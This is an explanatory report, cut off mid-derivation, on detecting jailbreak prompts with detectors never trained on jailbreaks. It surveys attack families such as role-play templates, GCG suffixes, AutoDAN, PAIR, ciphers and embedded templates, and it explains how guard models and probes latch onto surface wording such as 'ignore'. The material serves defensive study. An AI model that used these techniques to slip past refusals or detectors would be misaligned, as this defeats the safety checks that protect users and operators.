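# Zero-shot jailbreak detection: recognising disguised harmful prompts without training on jailbreak templates

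## What is zero-shot jailbreak detection?

Zero-shot jailbreak detection is the task of recognising jailbreak prompts with a detector that was not trained on any. A jailbreak prompt is a text that gets a large language model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Developers train chat models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding wordings that get round the refusal, so many operators place a separate detector beside the model. They do this partly because retraining a large model is slow and expensive. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) note in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* that a model's safety training often lags the newest attacks by months, while an operator can update a separate detector much more often.

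Most jailbreak detectors learn from collections of known jailbreaks. New jailbreaks keep appearing, so it matters how well a detector works without any examples to learn from.

### Payload, template and jailbreak prompt

A jailbreak prompt consists of a payload and the template around it. In a harmless example, a publisher runs a chatbot about a crime novel and has trained it never to name the murderer. A reader asks "Who did it?" and the chatbot refuses to answer. The reader then writes half a page in which the chatbot plays a retired detective answering letters from an old colleague, and puts the same question in the last letter. The question is the payload, and the rest of the half page is the template. In real cases, the payload is something like a request for help with a weapon. The same request sent without a template is a plain harmful request.

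Piet and colleagues write a malicious prompt as e ∥ p, where e is the template, which they call an "exploit", and p is the payload joined to it. Many of their templates come from JailbreakChat, a website where users shared and voted on jailbreaks in 2023, and contain a placeholder into which the user pastes a request. Any of these templates can be combined with any payload, so the number of possible prompts grows quickly. The evaluation in *AlcaTRAz* (2026), for example, applies 22 attacks to 1,120 harmful requests and also includes the unmodified requests, for a total of 25,760 test prompts.

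A jailbreak template need not be harmful in itself. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) lists example prompts, including two that begin with the same storyteller introduction, one asking for fake news and the other for a holiday story. Only the fake news request is unsafe, so a detector that reacted to the introduction alone would wrongly flag the holiday story request.

Some attacks alter the payload instead of placing it intact inside a template. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) separates "wrapper" attacks, which leave the request intact within a longer text, from "re-writer" attacks, which rephrase it or break it up. In a re-writer attack, the template and payload can't be cleanly separated. The paper's method has to find the original request within the jailbreak prompt, so its training uses only wrappers.

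### The main kinds of attack

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences, sort attacks by how they come about:

- In manual attacks, people write the template by hand, often as role-play, and pass it around.
- Optimisation-based attacks run a search algorithm that alters the prompt until the model complies; GCG produces a suffix of odd characters this way, and AutoDAN produces readable text.
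- Generation-based attacks use a second language model to write the prompt, and in PAIR that model revises its attempts in the light of the target's replies.
- Implicit attacks disguise the request by swapping words, splitting it into parts, encoding it, or translating it into a language in which the model's safety training is weak.
- Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation that starts out innocently.

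Research on multi-turn attacks is thinner, and most of the tests discussed below use a single prompt.

Researchers have no agreed list of attack families. *AlcaTRAz* uses seven and counts ciphers and low-resource languages as separate families, while Wang and colleagues put both under implicit attacks. Whether an attack counts as "unseen" can therefore depend on the list. If a detector is trained on ciphers and tested on translations into low-resource languages, the test covers a new family under *AlcaTRAz*'s list but not under Wang and colleagues'.

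### Where a detector can sit

A detector can check a prompt before it reaches the protected model (the language model that the detector guards). One example is PromptGuard, a classifier that Meta trained on adversarial data to tell benign prompts from jailbreaks and injected instructions. Blocking a prompt at this stage saves the computation needed to generate an answer, but the detector can use only the prompt's text, which some attacks make look harmless.

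A detector can also use signals from inside the protected model as it processes the prompt. Some detectors use hidden states, the vectors of numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. Others use gradients, which measure how strongly the model's output would respond to small changes. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so people who can reach the model only through a commercial interface can't use them.

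The last place a detector can look is the model's answer. A harmful answer can be easier to spot than a disguised question, but the user has to wait while the model writes it and the detector checks it. Some systems check more than one place.

Wang and colleagues count an attack on a guarded model as successful only if the detector lets the exchange through and the model produces something harmful. A prompt can therefore be an attack and still fail. Piet and colleagues let their prompt detector classify failed attempts either way. Most of the tests below are stricter and require the detector to flag every jailbreak prompt, whatever the model would have answered.

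### The formal setting

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alert*, set out the task formally in January 2026, alongside a detector of their own built for it. They start from benign prompts and plain harmful requests. An attack is a function JB that turns a plain harmful request x into a jailbreak prompt JB(x), a notation that covers wrappers and re-writers alike. The two datasets are then:

training set = {(x, 0) : x benign} ∪ {(x, 1) : x plain harmful}

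test set = {(x, 0) : x benign} ∪ {(JB(x), 1) : x plain harmful}

Plain harmful requests and jailbreak prompts both get label 1, meaning "flag this", because both carry malicious intent. But the harmful prompts in training are plain requests, while those in the test are jailbreak prompts. The detector learns to tell a request for a bomb recipe from a request for a cake recipe, and is then tested on whether it can find the bomb request inside a story, a program or a string of noise. This setup assumes that a jailbreak template can keep the model from refusing the harmful request without removing every trace of it.

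For the benign half of the test, Lin and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite each harmful request into a harmless one with the same sentence structure and tone, so that a detector could not tell them apart by style alone. But these benign prompts have no jailbreak template around them, so a detector that flagged any unusual template, whatever it contained, would pass as easily as one that recognised the harmful request inside.

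The same paper distinguishes two easier settings. In full-shot detection, every attack in the test also appears in the training data. In few-shot detection, only some of them do. For example, if the test contains prompts made by two methods, AutoDAN and Adaptive Attack, a full-shot detector has trained on both, a few-shot detector on only one, and a zero-shot detector on neither. In machine learning, "few-shot" usually means learning from a handful of examples, but a few-shot detector in Lin and colleagues' sense may have trained on thousands of jailbreak prompts, as long as some attacks in the test are new to it.

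*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) works under nearly the same restriction. It collected about 5,500 prompts to train its detector and filtered out the jailbreaks, so that every attack in the test would be new.

### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each prompt a score and flag it when the score exceeds a threshold. The invented counts below show how one detector might score 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 benign prompts.

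| Score | Jailbreak prompts | Benign prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 60 | 2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 20 |
| Below 0.4 | 10 | 70 |

With the threshold at 0.6, the detector flags 80 jailbreak prompts and 10 benign ones.

- The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 80/100, or 80%. Some papers report the remainder, here 20%, as the false-negative rate or "pass guardrail rate".
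- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that it flags: 10/100, or 10%.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: (80 + 90)/200, or 85%.
- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks: 80/90, or 89%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It works out as 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 10 + 20), where the 10 are false alarms and the 20 are misses, and comes to 0.84.

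Accuracy, precision and F1 depend on the mix of prompts in the test. With 1,000 benign prompts in the same proportions, TPR and FPR stay the same, but accuracy rises to 89% and F1 drops to 0.57.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves across its full range. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC for the table is 0.90 if prompts in the same band count as ties. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts TPR to 60% and FPR to 2% but does not change AUROC. AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, also requires no threshold, but it depends on the proportion of attacks among the prompts.

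Published accuracy and F1 scores can show when a detector is worthless because it gives every prompt the same verdict. On a test with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, a detector that flags nothing has an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 0. One that flags everything also has an accuracy of 50%, but its F1 is 0.67. Both cases occur in Lin and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B on payloads from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. JBShield, a detector that uses the model's internal representations, had an accuracy of 50.00 and an F1 of 0.00 on all three attacks when its settings came only from benign and plain harmful prompts, so it flagged nothing. Self-Examination, which asks a language model for a verdict, scored 50.00 and 66.67 on two of the three attacks, so it flagged every prompt there.

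None of these numbers measures harm prevented. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 40 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, and only 3 met their stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore interpret TPR only as the share of attack prompts caught.

### What "zero-shot" leaves out

Researchers agree that "zero-shot" means doing without something. They disagree about what.

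Lin and colleagues call a detector zero-shot only if it uses no jailbreak templates, either in training or in setting its threshold. They therefore exclude three methods that score prompts without any training on attacks: GradSafe, a filter based on perplexity (how improbable a text looks to a language model), and FJD, the method from *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025). All three need a threshold, and according to Lin and colleagues, users typically set it by scoring benign and jailbreak samples and tuning by hand, so the methods still rely on knowledge of the attacks.

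Xie and colleagues call the training-free version of their method GradSafe-Zero and describe it as zero-shot. It is neither fine-tuned nor adapted to the dataset it is tested on, whereas a second version, GradSafe-Adapt, fits a small classifier to that dataset's training half. GradSafe-Zero uses a threshold of 0.25 on both of its benchmarks, but Xie and colleagues don't explain how they chose it, so their paper neither supports nor refutes Lin and colleagues' charge. A stronger objection to the zero-shot label is that the method compares each new prompt with a reference built from two safe and two unsafe examples, and one of the unsafe examples is an extended template from JailbreakChat.

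Xie and colleagues also use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably. One of their benchmarks, XSTest, consists of short requests without templates, so their zero-shot result on it is for detecting plain harmful requests. That is reasonable to measure, but it is a different task from the one Lin and colleagues define.

The looser usage is still common. Tehabsim and colleagues refer to GradSafe's "official zero-shot" configuration. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) applies the term to a detector of prompt injections (instructions planted in text that a model processes) because the detector needs no retraining or prior knowledge of attack types.

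In a third sense, "zero-shot" means prompting a general-purpose language model to classify a prompt as safe or unsafe, without giving it any worked examples. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) classifies GPT-4 and o3 as "zero-shot detectors" in this sense. Xie and colleagues use the term the same way for GPT-4 and Llama-2 7B, which they told to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". On XSTest, Llama-2 caught 99% of the unsafe prompts with a precision of 0.51, which implies that it also flagged about three quarters of the safe ones. GPT-4 caught 97% and flagged roughly one safe prompt in nine. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether such a model is also zero-shot in Lin and colleagues' sense, because its developer may well have included jailbreaks in its safety training. The same uncertainty applies to any detector that uses a safety-trained model's internals.

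In this report, "zero-shot" means that the detector itself was not trained on any jailbreak prompts. A detector is strictly zero-shot if its threshold and reference set were also chosen without using jailbreak prompts. We call a language model that gives a verdict without examples a prompted judge.

### Why the definition changes the scores

Suppose a new attack family appears, and the detector from the table scores all 100 of the attack prompts between 0.4 and 0.6. Against the same benign prompts, the AUROC is 0.80, which looks respectable. An operator who has never seen the attack keeps the threshold at 0.6, where the detector flags 10% of benign prompts and none of the new attack prompts, for an accuracy of 45% and an F1 of 0. A researcher with samples of the attack lowers the same detector's threshold to 0.4, where it catches all of the attack prompts at an FPR of 30%, for an accuracy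 of 85% and an F1 of 0.87.

A small change in a real detector's threshold can greatly change how many attacks it catches. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), on Llama-2 7B against one family of suffix attacks. MTK caught 11% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at 7.6%. Someone who could see the attack scores when choosing the threshold would know to accept the extra false alarms.

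A strictly zero-shot threshold has to be set on prompts other than jailbreaks. Tehabsim and colleagues use only benign ones. They score a calibration set and put the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores, where α is the false-positive rate they are willing to accept. Lin and colleagues also allow plain harmful requests, and they reset the thresholds of three rival methods on both kinds of prompt before comparing them with their own. They list no such step for GradSafe, which apparently ran with its published settings and had an average F1 of 24% on Llama 3 8B. Tehabsim and colleagues ported GradSafe to the same model and found an average AUROC of 0.95 over twelve attack families. The two studies used different attacks and benign prompts, so the figures do not contradict each other, but a threshold carried over from Llama-2 could explain part of the gap.

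Lin and colleagues' objection applies to accuracy, F1, precision and TPR, which depend on a threshold. It does not apply to AUPRC, Xie and colleagues' main measure, or to the AUC (another name for AUROC) in FJD's results, because neither needs a threshold.

Reference sets raise the same question, even when a method is evaluated with ranking scores. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them benign and half plain harmful requests. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful ones with prompts in the format of the suffix attack, none of them from the test, and reset the threshold on benign prompts. On Llama 3 8B, the TPR for that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, whereas swapping in 200 ordinary harmful requests left it at 0.2%. On Mistral 7B, however, the attack-format prompts lowered the TPR from 44% to 32%. It is not known how much GradSafe's performance depends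 on the one template among its four examples. Xie and colleagues varied the examples, but they measured the effect on XSTest, which contains no templated prompts.

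## Why do detectors trained on known templates miss new attacks?

A detector trained on known jailbreaks can do well by learning the wording of their templates and ignoring the harmful requests inside them. People reuse successful templates for many different requests, so the same sentences appear often in the training data's attacks and rarely in its benign prompts. A new family of attacks uses different wording, so a detector that learned only the old wording has few cues for recognising it.

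### How training rewards the shortcut

Training adjusts a classifier until it makes few errors on labelled examples, and any feature that predicts the labels will serve. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put this in terms of mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing tells us about another. They studied defences against prompt injection, a neighbouring problem, but the argument carries over. Let z be a prompt's label ("benign" or "attack") and φ(x) a surface feature of the prompt x, such as a phrase. The trouble starts when, in the training data,

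I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(semantic intent(x); z)

A classifier can then reach a low error by relying on φ(x), and training does not penalise it for ignoring intent. The inequality makes more sense as a claim about the cues that a classifier can easily pick up. A fixed phrase is easier to spot than harmful intent, which takes a different form in every payload. Taken literally, the inequality can't hold if the labels are correct, because intent then determines the label completely.

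In an invented example, a training set has 500 benign prompts and 500 jailbreak prompts. The jailbreak prompts come from five templates with 100 payloads each. Every template contains the phrase "if you have understood", which appears in none of the benign prompts. The payloads vary, but 70% of them include a word from a list of harm words such as "bomb" or "steal". Words from the list also appear in 5% of the benign prompts, for instance in a history question about the Second World War.

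The phrase provides 1 bit of information about the label, which is enough to determine it, while the presence of a harm word provides 0.37 bits. On the 1,000 prompts, a rule that flags the phrase makes no errors, while a rule that flags harm words makes 175, missing 150 attacks and flagging 25 benign prompts.

A real classifier would combine the two cues. Suppose it gives each prompt a score and flags anything above 0:

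score = 6 × (phrase present) + 2 × (harm word present) − 3

| Prompt | Harm word present | Harm word absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak, known template | 5 | 3 |
| Benign, no template | −1 | −3 |
| Jailbreak, new template without the phrase | −1 | −3 |
| Benign request in a known template | 5 | 3 |

The classifier is perfect on the training data and would also be perfect on fresh payloads in the same five templates, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem. But it misses all 100 jailbreak prompts written in a new template. On a test that also includes 100 benign prompts, its accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. It also flags any harmless request placed in a known template.

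The harm word still has some weight, and the AUROC on the new template is 0.825. As in the earlier example of a new attack family, the ranking is fairly good but the threshold is in the wrong place. More training on the same data would barely raise the harm word's weight. In logistic regression, a standard way to fit such a score, each example changes the weights in proportion to the gap between its predicted probability and its label. A score of 3 already corresponds to a 95% probability of an attack, so the known templates now change the weights very little.

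### The same shortcut in working detectors

Injected instructions often tell a model to ignore what came before, and *InjecGuard* (2024) found that guard models for prompt injection had learned to classify text as malicious based on words like "ignore" alone. ProtectAIv2, one of the best guard models on a standard benchmark at the time, and Meta's PromptGuard both flagged a harmless sentence because it contained that word.

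Li and colleagues tested five guard models on ordinary safe prompts and on 113 harmless prompts with three trigger words each. They then removed the trigger words from the second set:

| Guard model | Ordinary safe prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with trigger words flagged | Same prompts without trigger words flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
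| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last column matters most because the two sets of prompts differ in more than their trigger words. For ProtectAIv2, the words account for 30 of the 40 points by which the flag rate rose. For LakeraGuard, they account for only 11 of 49, so something else about those prompts must explain the rest. Deepset flags nearly all of them either way. Li and colleagues call the comparison causal evidence that surface tokens drive the verdicts. That claim holds well for ProtectAIv2 and PromptGuard 2 and less well for the others.

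Detectors can also learn surface features other than words. According to *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), attacks in prompt-injection data tend to come at the end of the input and disproportionately involve security-related tasks, such as checking a user's permissions. Li and colleagues tested the effect of position on a Llama 3 model fine-tuned with StruQ, a defence that trains models to resist injected instructions. They put two harmless questions from the MMLU exam set in each prompt, and the model refused 6% of the questions in first place and 90% of those in second place. Without the defence, it refused 0.5% and 4%.

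Detectors that check answers can learn a style in the same way. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that one detector, which weighs the words in a model's answer, had mostly learned to recognise tutorials through phrases such as "start by". The detector wrongly flagged harmless instructions and missed harmful content written as a story.

A dataset can also repeat the harmful request instead of the template. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the published prompts for one suffix attack, SAA, all contained the same request and differed mainly in their suffixes. A detector could score well on them by recognising that request, so the team built a replacement dataset with 850 different requests and also tested those requests without the suffix.

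### A detector trained in early 2023

Piet and colleagues measured how a detector trained on known templates performs over time. Their dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, came out in April 2025 and contains about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign ones, dated from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a log of conversations with a public chatbot.

About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts are built from only 76 JailbreakChat templates. Piet and colleagues simulated ten attacks a day by drawing templates at random. On average, they weighted half the draws by a template's total votes on the site, to imitate novices who use popular templates, and the other half by how fast its votes were rising, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest tricks. Another 900 prompts come from JailbreakHub, a collection from forums such as Reddit and Discord.

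Nearly every jailbreak prompt has a different payload, so a detector can't memorise common payloads. The main text that repeats is the template, and each JailbreakChat template occurs about 40 times on average. The templates also share stock phrases. When Piet and colleagues ran a plain text search on part of JailbreakHub for phrases such as "if you have understood", they found 318 prompts, of which 223 (70%) were reusable jailbreaks.

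Researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the first month of data and left it unchanged for the remaining nine. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its false-negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Allowing a false-positive rate of 1% lowered the false-negative rate in the last month to 2.5%.

Misses grew more than twentyfold, but the detector still caught most attacks at the end of the year. Piet and colleagues attribute its continued success to slow drift, since new jailbreaks of this kind borrow heavily from older ones. The sampling probably helped too, because a template from the first month could keep appearing for as long as it held votes. The 5.5% miss rate is therefore an average over familiar and new templates, and the rate on new ones alone is likely higher. The exact figure is also rather uncertain because it depends on very few false alarms. If the benign prompts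 are spread evenly, there are about 2,000 a month, and an FPR of 0.1% means two false alarms.

Model size made a difference. Over the whole period, at an FPR of 1%, the unchanged 3B model caught 98.0% of the attacks, while TinyLlama, about a third of its size, caught 93.5%. A larger model may well learn something more general than the exact wording of the attacks, though the experiment can't show what.

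Piet and colleagues restricted the dataset to single prompts written by people and reusable with any payload. This excludes multi-turn attacks, optimisation-based attacks and prompts written for one particular request, all of which should be harder to detect. They also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to evade it. Their figures therefore apply to ordinary users sharing templates in 2023, and an attacker who adapts could get past the detector much more often.

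Detection can get much worse when attacks change suddenly. In a separate test, Piet and colleagues generated 1,600 AutoDAN prompts and 1,200 GCG prompts, neither of which appears in the dataset, and ran them through a version of the detector they had retrained weekly. It caught 9% of the AutoDAN prompts and 12% of the GCG prompts, though it had missed almost nothing on the 2023 templates.

### Do probes learn phrasing or harm?

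A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. Those states reflect a prompt's meaning as well as its words, so a probe might be less easily misled by wording. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes use that meaning.

In one study, researchers trained probes to separate a dataset of benign prompts from one of plain harmful requests, using the hidden state of the prompt's last token in the model's last layer. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, accuracy was above 98% for every model. The probes did much worse on harmful requests from other datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on BeaverTailsEval caught 41.7% of the requests in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench, both standard test sets. A probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught 15.2% and 7.5%, respectively. Larger models did not help. With Llama 3.1 70B, the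 ForbiddenQuestions probe caught less than 1% of each set.

Sentence form may explain part of this. The benign prompts in that experiment came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, whereas ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe could tell them apart by grammar alone, and would then miss harmful requests phrased as instructions.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang, Wei and colleagues removed the harm and kept the phrasing. They had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in each request with innocent ones and leave the sentence structure alone, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that had learned harm should let these prompts through. In a further step, GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions so that they no longer sounded like the originals. The results for probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench were as follows:

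| Model | Accuracy on the original data | Harmless versions flagged | Reworded harmless versions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

Across all the combinations of models and datasets, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. (The paper gives these results as accuracies, and in one place predicts that a good probe's accuracy would fall on the harmless versions. That would only make sense if "malicious" were still the right answer, whereas the rest of its argument treats them as benign.)

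The probes reacted strongly to phrasing, and also to individual words. They flagged 40% to 80% of the safe half of XSTest, which has questions like "How to kill a Python process".

Changing the probe made little difference. With Gemma 3 4B, logistic regression and a small neural network had the same trouble with the harmless versions. Probes on the first and middle layers also failed on new datasets. Safety training in the underlying model did not clearly help either. For two of the three models, the probes did better on AdvBench with the base version than with the safety-trained version, although the paper describes the safety-trained versions as slightly better.

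For comparison, Wang, Wei and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. It reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original datasets, mostly above 95%. The datasets are therefore easy to separate by vocabulary, though the probes may not separate them that way. The harmless versions are better evidence, although some read oddly and a probe might flag them for that reason. Wang, Wei and colleagues did not reword the harmful requests in the same way, so we can't tell from this experiment how much harm the probes would still detect without the familiar phrasing.

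The models themselves could recognise the harm. When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked the same three models to classify the requests, they correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench and nearly all of the benign ones. The probes had not learned to use this information. Like the classifier in the invented example, each probe had trained on one benign dataset and one malicious one, and it could tell the two apart by phrasing alone. The study is therefore strong evidence against probes trained on such narrow data. It doesn't show how probes trained on more varied data would behave, and it did not test jailbreak templates.

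### When the payload is woven into the template

If a jailbreak uses a fixed template, a detector can strip off the template and judge the payload, because the payload sits in one slot, like the question in the last letter to the crime-novel chatbot.

*Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (Kim, Na and Choi, November 2025) describes templates that are harder to take apart. It distinguishes fixed templates from dynamic ones, where a language model writes a new context around each request, and proposes a third type, called embedded. To make an embedded template, a language model rewrites an existing template so that the request runs through several parts of the text while the overall structure stays the same. In the chatbot example, the old colleague might discuss the case from the start of the letters, mention the alibis in passing, and ask the retired detective which of them he never believed,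 without ever writing "Who did it?"

Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to combine 20 templates with 22 harmful requests, which gave 440 prompts. They then asked GPT-4o to pick the request behind each prompt from the list of 22, and it chose correctly 86.59% of the time. The intent is therefore usually still recognisable, but GPT-4o misidentified the request in about one in seven of the prompts it had written, even with the full list of requests, which a detector does not have.

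Kim and colleagues also measured how far prompts from the same template spread out when the request changes, using a small language model's embeddings (numerical representations of text). By two of their measures, the embedded prompts spread out more than five times as much as the fixed ones. This suggests that a detector trained on a few prompts from an embedded template would have a less uniform pattern to learn. But the two types of prompt came from different source templates, which may explain some of the gap. The embedded prompts also kept most of their source templates' vocabulary, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 means that two texts use exactly the same words. A detector that had learned a template's wording might therefore still recognise many of them. Kim and colleagues did not train a detector, so they did not measure how large either effect would be.

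Embedding a harmful request in the template's wording makes it harder to specify what a detector should learn. A fixed template keeps the request separate from the surrounding text, so a developer can vary one while keeping the other. This isn't possible with an embedded prompt, because changing the request also changes the template.

### Would more varied training data solve the problem?

If detectors learn templates because wording predicts the label, a developer could try to break that link by training on many different templates and adding benign prompts that use the same ones. The detector would then have to rely on the request itself to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones.

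In the invented training set, whether the detector catches attacks in new templates depends on which prompts the developer adds. Suppose the developer adds 500 benign prompts in the same five templates. Flagging the phrase alone now causes 500 errors in 1,500 prompts. The best rule is to flag only prompts that have both the phrase and a harm word, which makes 175 errors, compared with 200 for harm words alone. This rule still catches no attacks in a new template, because they lack the phrase. The developer also has to add plain harmful requests. With 500 of those, the phrase is equally common among harmful and benign prompts, so it carries no information about the label. Flagging harm words is now the best rule. It makes 350 errors in 2,000 prompts and catches 70 of 100 attacks in a new template.

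WildJailbreak, the dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), has this four-part design. It contains plain harmful requests, plain benign requests, and versions of both rewritten with jailbreak tactics collected from real users. It was built to train chat models to refuse attacks without also refusing harmless prompts that look like attacks, but it can train a detector too. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) counts 82,728 harmful and 78,710 benign prompts in the two rewritten groups, so jailbreak style alone does very little to predict whether a prompt is harmful. But when Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 1,500 of the dataset's attacks by topic, illicit trade and cybercrime were common, while adult content and child exploitation were rare. A detector trained on it may therefore learn some kinds of harm much better than others.

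Some evidence suggests that adding benign lookalikes to the training data helps. *Zero-shot detection of jailbreaking attempts in LLMs* (2025), a bachelor's thesis from BRAC University in Bangladesh, trained a classifier on known attack patterns and safe prompts that imitate the structure and tone of attacks. On unseen prompts that had worked against models such as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy rose from 62.22% to 73.33%. This evidence is weak because both percentages fit a test of 45 prompts, which would make the gain only five prompts, and because a set of successful jailbreaks can't be used to tell whether false alarms also rose.

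Training on varied attacks also helps, mainly when a new attack resembles an old one. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) sorted jailbreaks into types and trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, with one type left out each time. The classifier's AUC on the missing type stayed very high, but the share of attacks it missed rose to 8%. This is a milder form of the problem in the invented example, where the ranking stayed more reliable than the threshold. Detection was nearly perfect for three types in the "privilege escalation" group, because the training data still contained the other types in that group.

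*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different detector. After training on GCG prompts, the detector could also recognise prompts from Adaptive Attack, a method it had not seen. The paper concludes that a detector doesn't need examples of the exact attack but does need examples from the same group. A detector that performs well on an unseen attack may therefore have learned features shared by a group of attacks, which are more general than one template, rather than how to recognise harm.

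Benign lookalikes only cancel the cues they share with the attacks. Developers can only write them for templates they know, and the detector may still learn some other regularity in the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets at once and found that 28% to 44% of the most influential features, depending on the model, were shortcuts tied to particular datasets. Balancing the classes and reweighting the examples did not fix this. Even the invented classifier that ends up using harm words would miss a new attack that writes the request in a cipher, because neither the phrase nor the harm words would appear in readable form.

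## Can training on plain harmful requests be enough?

A developer can also leave jailbreak prompts out of the training data altogether. The detector then can't learn the wording of jailbreak templates, but it has to recognise attacks without any examples. Lin and colleagues define a setting in which the training data contains only benign prompts and plain harmful requests. This setting assumes that a disguised harmful request still leaves the same kind of trace inside the protected model as a plain one.

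Training a detector only on plain harmful requests can work only if the model represents harmful requests differently from benign ones and the jailbreak template preserves that difference. The crime-novel chatbot refuses when a reader asks "Who did it?", so something in its processing marks the question as forbidden. It answers when the same question arrives in the last letter to the retired detective. The template may have hidden the question so well that the model no longer marks it, leaving the detector nothing to find. Or the mark may still be there but no longer lead to a refusal, in which case a detector trained on plain requests could still find it.

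### Earlier evidence from hidden states

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) argued for the second case. They trained two simple classifiers, a linear one and a small neural network, on the hidden state of a prompt's last token at every layer. Their malicious prompts came from AdvBench and two similar test sets, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, accuracy was close to 80% after the first layer and passed 95% a few layers later. Base models, which have had no safety training, gave about the same results as chat models. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn to recognise unethical requests during pre-training, and that safety training connects this recognition to a refusal in the middle layers.

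They argue that a jailbreak breaks the connection but leaves the recognition intact. They imitated this break by replacing the last token's hidden state at layer 23 in a plain harmful request with one from a harmless request. Vicuna 7B then answered 79% of harmful requests, up from 11%, and Llama 3 8B answered 24%, up from 0.2%. Refusal can therefore fail even when the early layers have processed a harmful request as usual, but this experiment doesn't establish whether real jailbreaks work this way.

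Zhou and colleagues also made jailbreak prompts with GCG, AutoDAN and a third method, and trained classifiers to sort prompts into normal, malicious and jailbreak. With Llama 3 8B, the linear classifier reached 76% accuracy after the first layer and 99.6% after the fourth. But the training data for these classifiers included jailbreak prompts. Their high accuracy shows that jailbreak prompts and plain harmful requests differ inside the model, whereas a zero-shot detector needs them to be alike in some way. The classifiers would be just as accurate if jailbreak prompts lay closer to benign prompts than to harmful ones.

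*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) found differences between benign and jailbreak prompts in the layers of GPT-J, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Mamba2, which has a different architecture from the other three. The paper used these differences to choose which layers to skip in a Llama 3.1 8B model with its safety training removed. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of benign prompts. It is a useful defence, but the same limit applies because the method depends on differences learned from jailbreak prompts.

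High accuracy in early layers may not come from detecting harm. The two classes in Zhou and colleagues' first experiment came from different sources, so a classifier could separate them by vocabulary or style. Wang and colleagues trained a first-layer probe on Llama 3.1 8B that scored 97.9% on held-out prompts from its own datasets but caught only 23.3% of the requests in AdvBench. The middle-layer probe caught 31.7% and the last-layer probe 41.7%. The first layer did worst in all three models they compared, which is a problem for a detector that relies on early layers.

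### ALERT: choosing a layer

Lin and colleagues built ALERT, a detector that takes its signal from an early layer but is meant to extract better features there than the hidden states. Its design has three steps, the first of which is choosing the layer.

Lin and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on benign prompts, plain harmful requests and AutoDAN prompts based on XSTest. At each layer they averaged the hidden states over all tokens of a prompt, and then measured how far apart the classes lay with a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

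D(P, Q) = ½ [KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P)]

The true distributions are unknown, so they estimated each half from distances between prompts:

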